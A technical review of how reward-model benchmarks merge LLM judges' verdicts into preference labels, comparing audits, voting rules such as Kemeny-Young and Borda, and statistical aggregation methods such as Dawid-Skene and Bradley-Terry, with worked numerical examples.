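In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took their labels from one judge and used three others to audit it. Their dataset, LegalRewardBench, tests whether reward models prefer answers that rest on the supplied legal passages, and refusals when the passages don't contain the answer. Four LLMs answered 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with six different sets of passages, three of which left out the relevant passage.

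GPT-OSS-120B labelled each of the 2,400 responses for whether it attempted an answer and, if so, whether that answer was supported by the passages, correct and complete. If the passages contain the answer, the first of these criteria on which two responses differ determines which ranks higher. If they don't, a refusal ranks above any attempt. Franzone and colleagues dropped the ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 pairs.

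Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 120B then labelled the same responses, and Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from these labels. They report that 1,119 pairs (91.7%) kept their direction and 15 (1.2%) reversed. The other 86 presumably became ties.

The high overall figure comes mostly from easy decisions. In 957 of the pairs, one response answers and the other refuses, and nearly any judge can recognise a refusal. The audit preserved 99.8% of these pairs, so by subtraction it preserved only about 164 of the other 263 (62%). The four judges also agree most on the easy decision. Fleiss' kappa is 0.998 for whether a response attempts an answer, 0.77 for correctness, 0.72 for completeness and 0.38 for whether the passages support it. The last figure is low partly because most responses are fully supported, which raises chance agreement, but support from the passages is one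 of the main things the benchmark is meant to test.

The audit also can't reveal a fault in the rule that turns labels into preferences. When the passages contain the answer, the rule ranks an attempt above a refusal even if the attempt is wrong, and this part of the rule decided 610 of the 1,220 pairs. Every auditor will preserve a pair that ranks a wrong statement of the law above an honest refusal, because the same rule applies to all their labels. Experts wrote the questions, but no lawyer checked the labels, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among LLM judges doesn't replace such a check.

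### The circularity objection

If LLM judges supply a test's labels, other LLMs may score higher for sharing the judges' preferences and mistakes. This matters most when researchers use the results to argue that LLM judges beat other reward models, as Liu and colleagues do. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score at 78.9%. The best conventional reward model, which outputs a score without writing a verdict, reached 63.8%.

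Liu and colleagues raise the objection themselves and answer that their main judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, are not among the 19 models they tested. Only GPT-4.1 overlaps, they say, because it scored some items at an early stage. This answer does not cover related models. The tested models include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Kimi-K2, which is related to K2-Thinking, a model that helped filter part of the data.

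They also reply that people verified every label. This should have removed some bias, but the people used the same rubrics as the judges, so they could have accepted a label based on a poor rubric. Finally, they argue that conventional reward models, which share no architecture or training data with the judges, rank consistently across the groups of two, three and four reports. This adds little support, because the order of the conventional models would stay the same even if every LLM judge got an unfair bonus.

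The published scores show little sign that the judges favoured their own families. Two Qwen3 models, which had no part in the labelling, average 77.8%, about a point below Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 scores highest on pairs, at 91.9%, but falls to 60.1% when picking the best of three reports. A bias towards LLM judges in general is harder to rule out, but it can't fully explain their high scores, because the same models do badly when they score reports one at a time. Scoring this way lowers Qwen3-235B's result on pairs from 81% to 53%, partly because judges give so many reports the same score.

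VL-RewardBench gives a stronger hint of circularity, because GPT-4o drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs and wrote some of the responses. It scored 70.5% on those pairs, six points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat it in both of the other categories. GPT-4o may just be better at reasoning, and with 318 pairs the lead could be partly chance, but circularity would also raise its score. Filtering creates the opposite bias. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3% overall, well below guessing, on a test made up largely of pairs it had already misjudged.

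CropBench mostly avoids circularity because people supply every label. Builders of the other datasets could ask people to label a random sample without seeing the judges' order. If the LLM judges' lead over conventional reward models shrank on that sample, circularity would be a likely cause.

### The six pipelines compared

| Dataset | Job of the model votes | Judges and threshold | Human role | Reported outcome |
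|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | Decide labels | Factuality: two LLMs must agree; maths: majority vote | Spot checks for factuality; every maths item verified | About 3,000 prompts cut to 1,865 across all domains |
| DeepResearch RewardBench, by Liu and colleagues | Scores set the order | Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini; consistency filters | Three people rank independently, then discuss | Agreement of 63%, then about 85%; 331 items kept |
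| VL-RewardBench, by Li and colleagues | Find hard pairs | Four small models must all contradict the label | Staged checks of existing labels | 3,785 pairs cut to 932; mean kappa of 0.70 on a sample of the full dataset |
| Agent-RewardBench, by Men and colleagues | Estimate difficulty | Average accuracy of three small models | Three students screen labels | 1,443 entries cut to 1,136 |
| CropBench, by Sheng and colleagues | Set the number of people | Five judges; the vote split decides | Two to seven people label each pair without seeing votes | 106,995 pairs with human labels |
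| LegalRewardBench, by Franzone and colleagues | Audit one judge | GPT-OSS-120B labels; three other judges audit | No human check of the labels | 91.7% of directions preserved, 1.2% reversed |

The table does not give an error rate for the final labels, and reports of this kind seldom do. Agreement between annotators measures their consistency, and the number of removals depends on both the quality of the input and the strictness of the check. Blind relabelling of a random sample would give an estimate of the error rate. If 5% of 300 sampled labels were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The new annotators would make mistakes too, so disputed items would need a closer look.

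There is indirect evidence that the labels in VL-RewardBench and Agent-RewardBench are useful. Li and colleagues found that, across six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated at 0.91 and 0.95 with how much each judge helped two models by picking the best of eight answers. Men and colleagues found that, across five judges, accuracy on Agent-RewardBench correlated at 0.98 with the success of a web agent that the judge guided. But such correlations can stay high even when many labels are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82% and one that is right 70% of the time scores 66%, so their order doesn't change. Errors that favour one kind of model could change the order, and five or six judges are too few to detect that reliably.

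## Voting rules for merging rankings

Majority vote always settles a pair when an odd number of judges each pick a winner. With three or more responses, it can fail because no response comes first in more than half of the rankings, or because the majorities on separate pairs form a Condorcet cycle, as they did among the four judges in the worked example for RABench. If three judges ranked three responses at random, their majorities would form a cycle one time in 18.

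Cycles are common even in a single judge's verdicts. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each problem in two test sets. Its verdicts contained at least one cycle on 64% of the coding problems and 38% of the maths problems. These rates are less serious than they sound, because ten responses form 120 groups of three and a cycle in any one group is enough to count. A judge that chose at random would avoid cycles on only about one problem in ten million. Some of the ten programs were also probably equally good, and cycles among those do no harm.

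*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) traces the rules for handling such conflicts to two French writers, Jean-Charles de Borda in 1781 and Nicolas de Condorcet in 1785.

### Four rules applied to five judges

Suppose three judges rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and two judges rank them Y, Z, X. Let N(a, b) be the number of judges who rank a above b. Then N(X, Y) = 3, N(X, Z) = 3 and N(Y, Z) = 5. The four rules below use only these counts.

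Pairwise majority puts a above b if N(a, b) > N(b, a), where N(a, b) is the number of votes for a over b. For example, if X beats Y and Z by three votes to two, and Y beats Z by five to none, the order is X, Y, Z.

The Borda count gives a response one point each time a judge ranks it above another response:

B(a) = sum of N(a, b) over every other response b.

Y gets 2 + 5 = 7 points, X gets 3 + 3 = 6 and Z gets 2, so Y comes first. If m judges each rank all n responses, B(a) equals m × (n − the average rank of a), so sorting responses by average rank is equivalent to using the Borda count. Here, Y's average rank is 1.6 and X's is 1.8.

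A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote, plus half a point for each tie. X scores 2, Y scores 1 and Z scores 0. The size of a majority does not matter, so X's two narrow wins count for more than Y's one unanimous win.

The Kemeny-Young rule compares whole orders. For an order R, it counts the individual judgments that R contradicts:

D(R) = sum of N(b, a) over every pair in which R places a above b.

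The order with the smallest D wins. The order X, Y, Z contradicts four of the 15 judgments and Y, X, Z contradicts five, so X comes first again.

All four rules rank X and Y above Z, and they differ only in the label on the X–Y pair. But if a dataset keeps just one pair per prompt, with the top response as "chosen", the Borda count gives a different chosen response from the other three rules.

Pairwise majority and Kemeny-Young agree here because there is no cycle. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* notes that the majority order is the only Kemeny order in such cases. The two rules differ if two more judges join and rank the responses Z, X, Y. X now beats Y by 5–2, Y beats Z by 5–2, and Z beats X by 4–3. Because these majorities form a cycle, pairwise majority gives no order, and Copeland gives a three-way tie. Kemeny-Young reverses the narrowest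 majority and returns X, Y, Z, which contradicts eight pairwise judgments, while every other order contradicts at least ten.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for merging rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule returns a complete order, without cycles, for every possible set of rankings.
- If every judge ranks a above b, the result does too.
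- The order of a and b in the result depends only on how each judge orders a and b.
- No judge is a dictator, whose ranking the result follows whatever the others think.

The second condition is unanimity and the third is independence. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) defines both in much the same way and adds anonymity, which requires that the order of the inputs not affect the result. RABench's published pseudocode violates anonymity because it breaks some ties in favour of the judge listed first.

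Borda, Copeland and Kemeny-Young all violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without Z, the five judges would give X three Borda points and Y two, so X would win. Adding Z, which no judge ranks first, puts Y ahead of X. A builder who adds a weak response to every prompt could therefore change some "chosen" labels, even though every judge still ranks the original responses in the same order.

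Kemeny-Young fails independence only when majority preferences form a cycle. The seven judges' Kemeny order places X above Z, but without Y they would rank Z above X by 4–3.

The theorem leaves a dataset builder with workable options. It concerns every possible set of rankings, so majority vote can still give a clean order for a particular set, as it does for the five judges. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two responses, so a dataset of separate pairs avoids the problem until someone tries to build a ranking from them. It also assumes that the judges supply only rankings. Averaging their scores satisfies independence if a judge's score for one response doesn't depend on what else is in the list, but a 4 must then mean roughly the same thing to every judge.

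Arrow's conditions also do not measure accuracy. If one response really is better, a builder wants the rule that selects it most often, and a rule that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives can still do this well.

### The cost of finding a Kemeny order

Finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard, as *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes, so no known method stays fast on every input as the number of items grows. But preference datasets seldom have more than about ten responses per prompt, and a computer can check all 3.6 million orders of ten responses.

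Dynamic programming, the technique in RABench's algorithm, is much faster. For each set S of responses, the program stores K(S), the smallest number of contradicted judgments in any order of S. Some response a must come last in that order, so

K(S) is the smallest total, over all responses a in S, of K(S without a) plus the sum of N(a, b) over every other response b in S.

For ten responses, the program checks 5,120 choices of last response in total, which takes milliseconds. For 20 responses, it checks about ten million, which is still manageable.

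In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025) used a specialised solver to quickly find exact Kemeny orders for four datasets with 7 to 39 items. They had to use an approximation for 175 computer science departments, and its order contradicted 13.7% of the individual preferences, compared with 12.2% for the much simpler Copeland rule. An approximate Kemeny order may not be worth computing at that size.

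### Whether X or Y is the better choice

The best-known argument for Kemeny-Young comes from Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. It treats the judges' rankings as noisy evidence about a true order. Suppose each judge is right about each pair with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that all mistakes are independent. The five judges make 15 pairwise judgments, so if R is the true order, the likelihood of their rankings is proportional to

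p^(15 − D(R)) × (1 − p)^D(R).

Each extra contradiction multiplies this by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1, so the order with the fewest contradictions is the most likely. The table shows the probability of each order for two values of p, assuming all six were equally likely beforehand.

| True order | Contradicted judgments | Probability if p = 55% | Probability if p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 4 | 29.4% | 61.1% |
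| Y, X, Z | 5 | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Y, Z, X | 6 | 19.7% | 11.2% |
| X, Z, Y | 9 | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| Z, X, Y | 10 | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Z, Y, X | 11 | 7.2% | 0.2% |

X, Y, Z is the most likely order in both columns, but X is not always the response most likely to be best. At 55% accuracy, the two orders that start with Y add up to 43.8%, while the two that start with X add up to 40.2%. X overtakes Y at about 59% accuracy, and at 70% it leads by 62% to 37%. This fits Young's caveat that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option, even though Kemeny-Young finds the most likely ranking.

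Good LLM judges probably exceed 59% on most tasks, as GPT-5.1 did in Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison with human labels. X is the better choice under these assumptions.

The assumption that judges are equally accurate on every pair is doubtful, though. Brocai and Becker's data on flipped verdicts suggest that judges are more accurate when two responses differ widely in quality. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when comparing neighbours in the true order and 80% of the time when comparing the best response with the worst. Then Y, X, Z becomes about 1.3 times as likely as X, Y, Z, because if X, Y, Z were the true order, two of the five judges would have got the easiest pair wrong by ranking Z above X.

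The Bradley-Terry model also treats wide gaps as easier to judge, and it too favours Y. When every judge compares every pair, the model ranks items by their total number of wins, which is the Borda count. Fitted to the 15 judgments, it gives Y a 58% chance of beating X, although three of the five judges preferred X. Training a reward model on all the individual judgments would therefore push it towards Y, while training it on the majority labels would push it towards X.

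The best choice also depends on whether the judges are independent. If the three judges who rank X first are versions of the same model, their votes together may be worth little more than one, and Y would then win under all four rules. If the judges disagree because their tastes differ, there may be no true order. Y is then the safer choice, since two judges rank X last and none ranks Y last.

Y has a slightly stronger case than X as the single "chosen" response for a typical LLM panel. But the evidence for ranking either above the other is weak, and a builder would probably lose little by dropping the X-Y pair and keeping Y over Z, which all five judges support.

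### Abstaining on disputed pairs

A partial order is an order that leaves some pairs undecided. Kadekodi and colleagues build one by sorting items into tiers, so that only items in different tiers have a preference between them. The builder sets a dissent parameter τ, below one half, which is the largest share of judges that any preference in the result may overrule. The algorithm then works as follows:

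1. For each pair, count the judges who rank a at least as high as b.
2. Draw an arrow from a to b if this count exceeds τ times the number of judges.
3. Put two items in the same tier if the arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other items.
4. Order the tiers along the remaining arrows.

With τ = 0.4, the five judges' rankings give the full order X, Y, Z. With any smaller τ, two votes are enough for an arrow, so arrows run both ways between X and Y and between X and Z. All three responses then fall into one tier, and the result contains no preferences, even though all five judges rank Y over Z. Tiers lose this preference because putting Y and Z in different tiers would also place X above or below at least one of them, which would overrule at least two judges.

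A builder who only needs pairs can avoid this by ignoring tiers and keeping each pair that has enough support. Y over Z would meet any threshold. Unanimous pairs never form a cycle, but pairs with less support can. Ruling out every cycle among n responses requires each pair to have support from more than (n − 1)/n of the judges, which means more than two-thirds for three responses and more than nine-tenths for ten.

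The share of pairs that a tiered order leaves undecided depends heavily on the data. For five rankings of 20 US law schools, Kadekodi and colleagues' method left 40.5% of pairs undecided when it required unanimity and 4.2% at its most permissive setting. For 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, requiring unanimity left every pair undecided, and the method produced a full order only when it could overrule 48% of people. For the 175 computer science departments, 95.5% of pairs remained undecided even at the most permissive setting. Missing judgments leave more pairs undecided, because the method counts them as ties.

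In return, the preferences that remain are stable. Adding an item can merge tiers, but it can never reverse a preference between existing items. Kadekodi and colleagues also flipped a random 10% of the individual preferences about law schools, and repeated this 100 times. The flips reversed at most 3.7% of the pairs in the Borda order and none in the tiered order. They reversed up to 45.8% of the pairs in the exact Kemeny order, perhaps because several very different orders were nearly tied.

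One experiment suggests that abstaining can also help training. Kadekodi and colleagues merged five people's toxicity labels for 350 chatbot conversations and trained a small classifier on the merged labels. The classifier had a balanced error rate (the average of its error rates on toxic and harmless conversations) of 39.9% when tested against the labels of 118 other people, compared with 44.5% for one trained on Borda labels. This is a single test with five annotators and no LLM judges. For preference pairs, dropping the disputed ones also removes close calls from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions.

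### PGED: merging the judges' graphs and removing cycles

Hu and colleagues' method always returns a complete order. The published version of their paper, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, calls the method PGED, short for "preference graph ensemble and denoise". It has four steps:

1. Each judge compares every pair of responses, in both orders to reduce position bias. The program draws an arrow from each winner to the loser.
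2. The program merges the judges' arrows. The weight of an arrow is the number of votes for it minus the number against.
3. It removes the arrows with the smallest total weight that will break every cycle.
4. It counts how many other responses the remaining arrows lead to from each response, and ranks the responses by this number.

For the seven judges above, the arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z each have a weight of 3, and the arrow from Z to X has a weight of 1. Removing the lightest arrow breaks the cycle. The remaining arrows lead from X to two other responses, from Y to one and from Z to none, so the order is X, Y, Z.

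This is also the Kemeny order. On each pair, any order must contradict at least as many votes as the minority cast. Overruling the majority adds more contradictions, and step 3 minimises these extra ones. If the program does step 3 exactly, PGED is Kemeny-Young applied to pairwise verdicts.

Hu and colleagues used a fast approximation from 1993 instead. It repeatedly takes the response whose outgoing arrows most exceed its incoming ones and ranks it next. The pseudocode counts arrows and ignores their weights, although the actual code may differ. In the seven-judge cycle, each response has one arrow in and one out, so the pseudocode could start with Y and return Y, Z, X, which discards a 5–2 majority to keep a 4–3 one. With ten responses, the exact calculation takes so little compute that this risk seems unnecessary.

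The paper also proves that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough independent judges. If there are ten responses, a full true order and judges who are right on 70% of pairs, the chance of failure is at most

90 × e^(−0.02N),

where N is the number of judges. This bound falls below 5% only with 375 judges. It is a worst-case limit, and real performance should be much better, but it offers no assurance for a panel of three.

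In the experiments, Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question in five test sets, which cover code, maths, general instructions and research-style questions. Three small judges (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) then chose among the responses.

| How the response was chosen | Average score on the five test sets |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.29 |
| Mistral-7B, the best of the small judges | 52.73 |
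| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.07 |
| Votes of the three small judges | 53.73 |
| The three judges' merged graph, with cycles | 54.87 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles removed | 55.02 |
| PGED with the three small judges | 56.05 |

PGED scored 2.3 points higher than voting by the judges, and removing cycles accounted for about half of that gain. Hu and colleagues describe the voting baseline as choosing the response with the most votes in pairwise comparisons. Taken literally, this is the Borda count, so the result is some evidence for Kemeny-style merging over Borda.

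The gains are small in absolute terms. The largest, 4.6 points on the coding set, amounts to seven or eight of 164 problems. With PGED, the small judges together beat Qwen2-72B by 3.0 points, but by only 1.0 when the large judge's cycles are removed too.

Better judges improved results more than a better voting rule did. Replacing the small judges with three larger models raised PGED's average to 60.89. Adding a fourth small judge raised it only to 56.39, and weighting the small judges by accuracy raised it only to 56.23. Builders can also save money by skipping some comparisons. Comparing only half of the pairs, chosen partly at random and partly where the ranking was most uncertain, gave an average of 54.91 and kept about three-quarters of the gain over random choice.

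Hu and colleagues also used PGED to select training data. The judges picked the best of eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the winners. A reward model gave the trained model an average score of 67.17, compared with 66.14 for training on randomly picked responses and 66.65 for training on the longest ones. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 63.50, 61.30 and 62.52. The comparison did not include a plain vote, so it doesn't show whether removing cycles improved the training data.

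### Comparisons between ranking rules

Hu and colleagues also compared rules on a larger task, ranking 30 chatbots. PGED ranked the chatbots' answers to each question, and several rules then merged these rankings across questions. The correlation with the published AlpacaEval leaderboard was 0.67 for the Borda count, 0.71 for Kemeny and 0.77 for a rule they call pairwise majority. But they describe pairwise majority as choosing the order that agrees with the most pairwise judgments, which is the same as Kemeny's choice of the order that contradicts the fewest. The two rules should therefore give the same result unless several orders tie. The gap of 0.06 probably comes from how the programs searched for an order, which makes the table a poor guide to the rules.

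Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymised answers, including their own. They merged the rankings for each question with eight rules and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. These are the averages for a general set of questions:

| Rule | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
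|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Kendall | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| Spearman | 0.289 | 0.328 |
| Instant runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |
| Best single model | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny-Young works best, but the evidence is weak. Dodgson, which favours options that need the fewest changes to the rankings to beat all others, scores highest on the Kendall measure. The "average" rule is presumably average rank, which should match Borda, yet the two differ by 0.026 on that measure, more than Borda and Kemeny-Young do. Details such as the handling of ties may therefore matter as much as the choice of rule. The correlations also vary widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for Kemeny-Young's Pearson correlation. The model rankings in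 the paper imply only about 48 questions, so the standard error of the mean correlation is about 0.08.

The result for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the model with the fewest first-place votes, is suspicious. The same rankings give a positive correlation under every other rule, so the program may have listed the eliminated models in reverse order.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect reference for this purpose. It ranks models by their overall performance, and the best model overall won't write the best answer to every question. A rule that correctly identified an unusually good answer from a weak model would score lower for doing so.

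The study gives better evidence that merging limits a judge's preference for its own answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0, while the other models gave it 3.9. Leaving out the models' verdicts on themselves changed Haiku's average position in the merged Kemeny ranking by only 0.04. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was affected more, dropping 0.31 places.

The choice of rule matters less when there is more data. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to the results of 20 models on four maths competitions, with 80 attempts per question. With all 80 attempts, the methods' rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by plain accuracy, and between 19 and 34 methods matched it exactly. A few voting rules deviated most. With one attempt per question, even the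 best methods reached only about 0.86. The study used records of right and wrong answers rather than judges' opinions, but a preference dataset typically has only three to five judges per prompt, which makes it closer to the single-attempt case.

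## Statistical models that weight the judges

Voting rules count every judge equally. A statistical model makes assumptions about how often each judge errs, then finds the label or order that makes the observed votes most probable. It can give accurate judges more weight, and it attaches a probability to each label, which a builder can use to decide which pairs people should check.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

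The oldest such model is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that one of two answers is right, that each of n judges picks it with the same probability p, and that the judges err independently. For an odd number of judges,

P(majority is right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With five judges at 70% accuracy, exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Three such judges reach 78.4% and eleven reach 92.2%. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided that p is above one half. Below one half the effect reverses, and five judges at 40% give a majority that is right only 31.7% of the time.

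LLM judges don't satisfy the theorem's independence assumption. Two independent judges who each matched human labels 70% of the time would agree with each other on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. The three judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison agreed on about 82%, so their errors overlap far more than those of independent judges would.

The assumption of equal accuracy matters too. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the strong judge and at least one weak judge are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 75.6%), or if the strong judge is wrong and both weak ones are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 3.6%). That adds up to 79.2%, so the builder would do better to use the strong judge alone.

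### Log-odds weights

The best weights for independent judges of known accuracy follow from comparing two probabilities. If A is the better response, a judge with accuracy p votes for A with probability p. If B is better, the same judge votes for A with probability 1 − p. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

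log-odds that A is better = sum of w over judges who chose A − sum of w over judges who chose B, where w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This assumes that A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted. The builder picks A if the total is positive. No other rule is right more often under these assumptions, because this one always gives the more probable label.

A judge with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six weak judges to outvote the strong one. In the panel of three, the strong judge always decides, which brings accuracy back to 90%. The weak votes still affect confidence in the result. The strong judge's choice has a 95% chance of being right if both weak judges agree with it and an 80% chance if both disagree.

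Weighting three judges doesn't change the result when their accuracies are fairly similar. If they are 80%, 70% and 70% accurate, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, so any two judges still outvote the third. When all three judges are better than chance, these weights produce either a plain majority vote or the best judge's verdicts.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, extends the jury theorem to judges of unequal accuracy. With log-odds weights, the chance of error is at most

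½ × the product of 2√(p(1 − p)) over all judges.

Each judge who is right 70% of the time multiplies this limit by 0.92, and each 90% judge multiplies it by 0.60. A judge who guesses leaves it unchanged. A 30% judge helps as much as a 70% one, because its negative weight turns its vote into a vote for the other response. The limit is loose. For five 70% judges it is 32%, about twice the real error rate of 16.3%.

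Judges can also err more in one direction than the other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the weights for this case. Suppose that A always appears first, and that a judge with position bias votes for A 95% of the time when A is better and 45% when B is better. Its vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by only 0.95/0.45 ≈ 2.1. Its vote for B goes against its bias and is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.05 = 11.

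In practice, builders have to estimate each judge's accuracy. A judge that gets 18 of 20 gold-labelled pairs right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%, which corresponds to weights from 0.8 to 4.4. Li's default method in effect adds one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record. This lowers this judge's weight from 2.20 to 1.85 and keeps a judge from dominating the panel because of a short lucky streak.

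### Dawid-Skene: estimating accuracy without gold labels

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the labels and the judges' error rates together, using only the votes. A common version works like this:

1. Label every pair by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's confusion matrix, which records how often the judge votes A or B when the current label is A, and how often when it is B.
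3. Use these matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, as with the log-odds weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Each pair now counts as partly A and partly B, in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose five judges vote on 20 pairs. The table shows ten of the pairs, and the other ten are the same with A and B swapped.

| Pairs | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority |
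|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 6 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 7 | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 8 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 9 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 10 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

Judges 1 and 2 match the majority label on nine of the ten pairs, and judges 3, 4 and 5 match it on seven. The swapped pairs give the same rates for label B. The estimated accuracy for both labels is therefore 90% for judges 1 and 2 and 70% for the others.

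Step 3 changes only the label of pair 10. If A is better, the probability of these five votes is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0034. If B is better, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0219. The probability of B is 0.0219 / (0.0219 + 0.0034), or 86%, so the two judges with better records outvote the other three. The second round raises the estimates for judges 1 and 2 to 98% and lowers the others to 62%, which raises the probability of B on pair 10 above 99%.

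This result is right if judges 1 and 2 are independent. But they vote identically on every pair and may be two versions of one model. In that case judge 2 adds no information, and the first-round calculation should count their two votes for B as one. The odds are then 9 to 12.7, and A is the better guess at 59%. Dawid-Skene can't make this correction because it assumes that judges err independently given the true label, so it counts agreement between two copies as two pieces of evidence. Each round then makes the mistake look more certain. If three of the five judges were copies, they would win every vote in step 1 and start with perfect records, and collecting more pairs would not help.

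The measured gains over majority vote are small. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) tested Dawid-Skene on two sets of true-or-false judgments and on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points with panels of eight to ten small judges, and gained at most 0.5 points with five judges, each with about 70 billion parameters. Li found a gain of 0.5 points for 38 judges on JudgeBench and 2.5 points for 104 judges, most of them reward models, on RewardBench. None of these gains required gold labels.

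### Bradley-Terry scores with a reliability for each judge

Dawid-Skene treats every pair of responses separately, but when a prompt has several responses, the pairs share information. The Bradley-Terry model, described in the first section, uses this shared information by giving each response i one score, s_i. Fitting the model means finding scores that make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

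Some LLM judges also reveal a probability for each verdict. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call a fit to plain verdicts "hard" Bradley-Terry and a fit to the probabilities "soft". Fitting the soft version to a whole panel gives the same scores as averaging the judges' probabilities first, so every judge still counts equally. Their extension, BT-sigma, adds a parameter σ for each judge:

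P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_i − s_j)/σ_k)).

If response i leads by one point, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer it 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 only 62%. Fitting the scores multiplies each judge's evidence by 1/σ, so a judge with a low σ has more influence.

The program can estimate σ without gold labels because unreliable judges tend to contradict themselves. No set of scores can fit a judge whose preferences form a cycle, so the best fit gives that judge a high σ, which moves all predictions for that judge towards 50%. Across eight small judges on a set of news summaries, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with human rankings.

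A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle and could receive a low σ. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not remove a bias shared by a consistent majority, and that votes alone can't distinguish such a majority from one that is right.

They tested the methods on SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and on Topical-Chat, which has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

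| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Hard BT-sigma | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| BT-sigma | 50.5 | 59.8 |

The comparison does not include a plain majority vote. The closest substitute is hard Bradley-Terry, which BT-sigma beats by about three points on both sets. But Gemma-2-9B alone scored 50.4 on SummEval with soft Bradley-Terry, so the panel of eight barely improved on its best member. BT-sigma is useful here because it reached this level without human labels to identify Gemma as the best judge, even though one model on the panel scored only 15.7.

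BT-sigma needs token probabilities, which Qian and colleagues took from open-weight models. Its hard version needs only verdicts, and scored one point higher than hard Bradley-Terry on SummEval and nearly three points higher on Topical-Chat, where individual judges were less consistent.

### Judges with different preferences

A single reliability number can't describe a judge that is good at one thing and bad at another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a second term to the model:

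log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + U_k · (V_i − V_j).

Here μ contains the consensus scores and γ_k measures how strongly judge k follows them, so γ corresponds to 1/σ in BT-sigma. The last term describes the remaining disagreement. V contains each response's position on one or more hidden scales, such as technical correctness versus polish, and U shows which end of each scale a judge favours.

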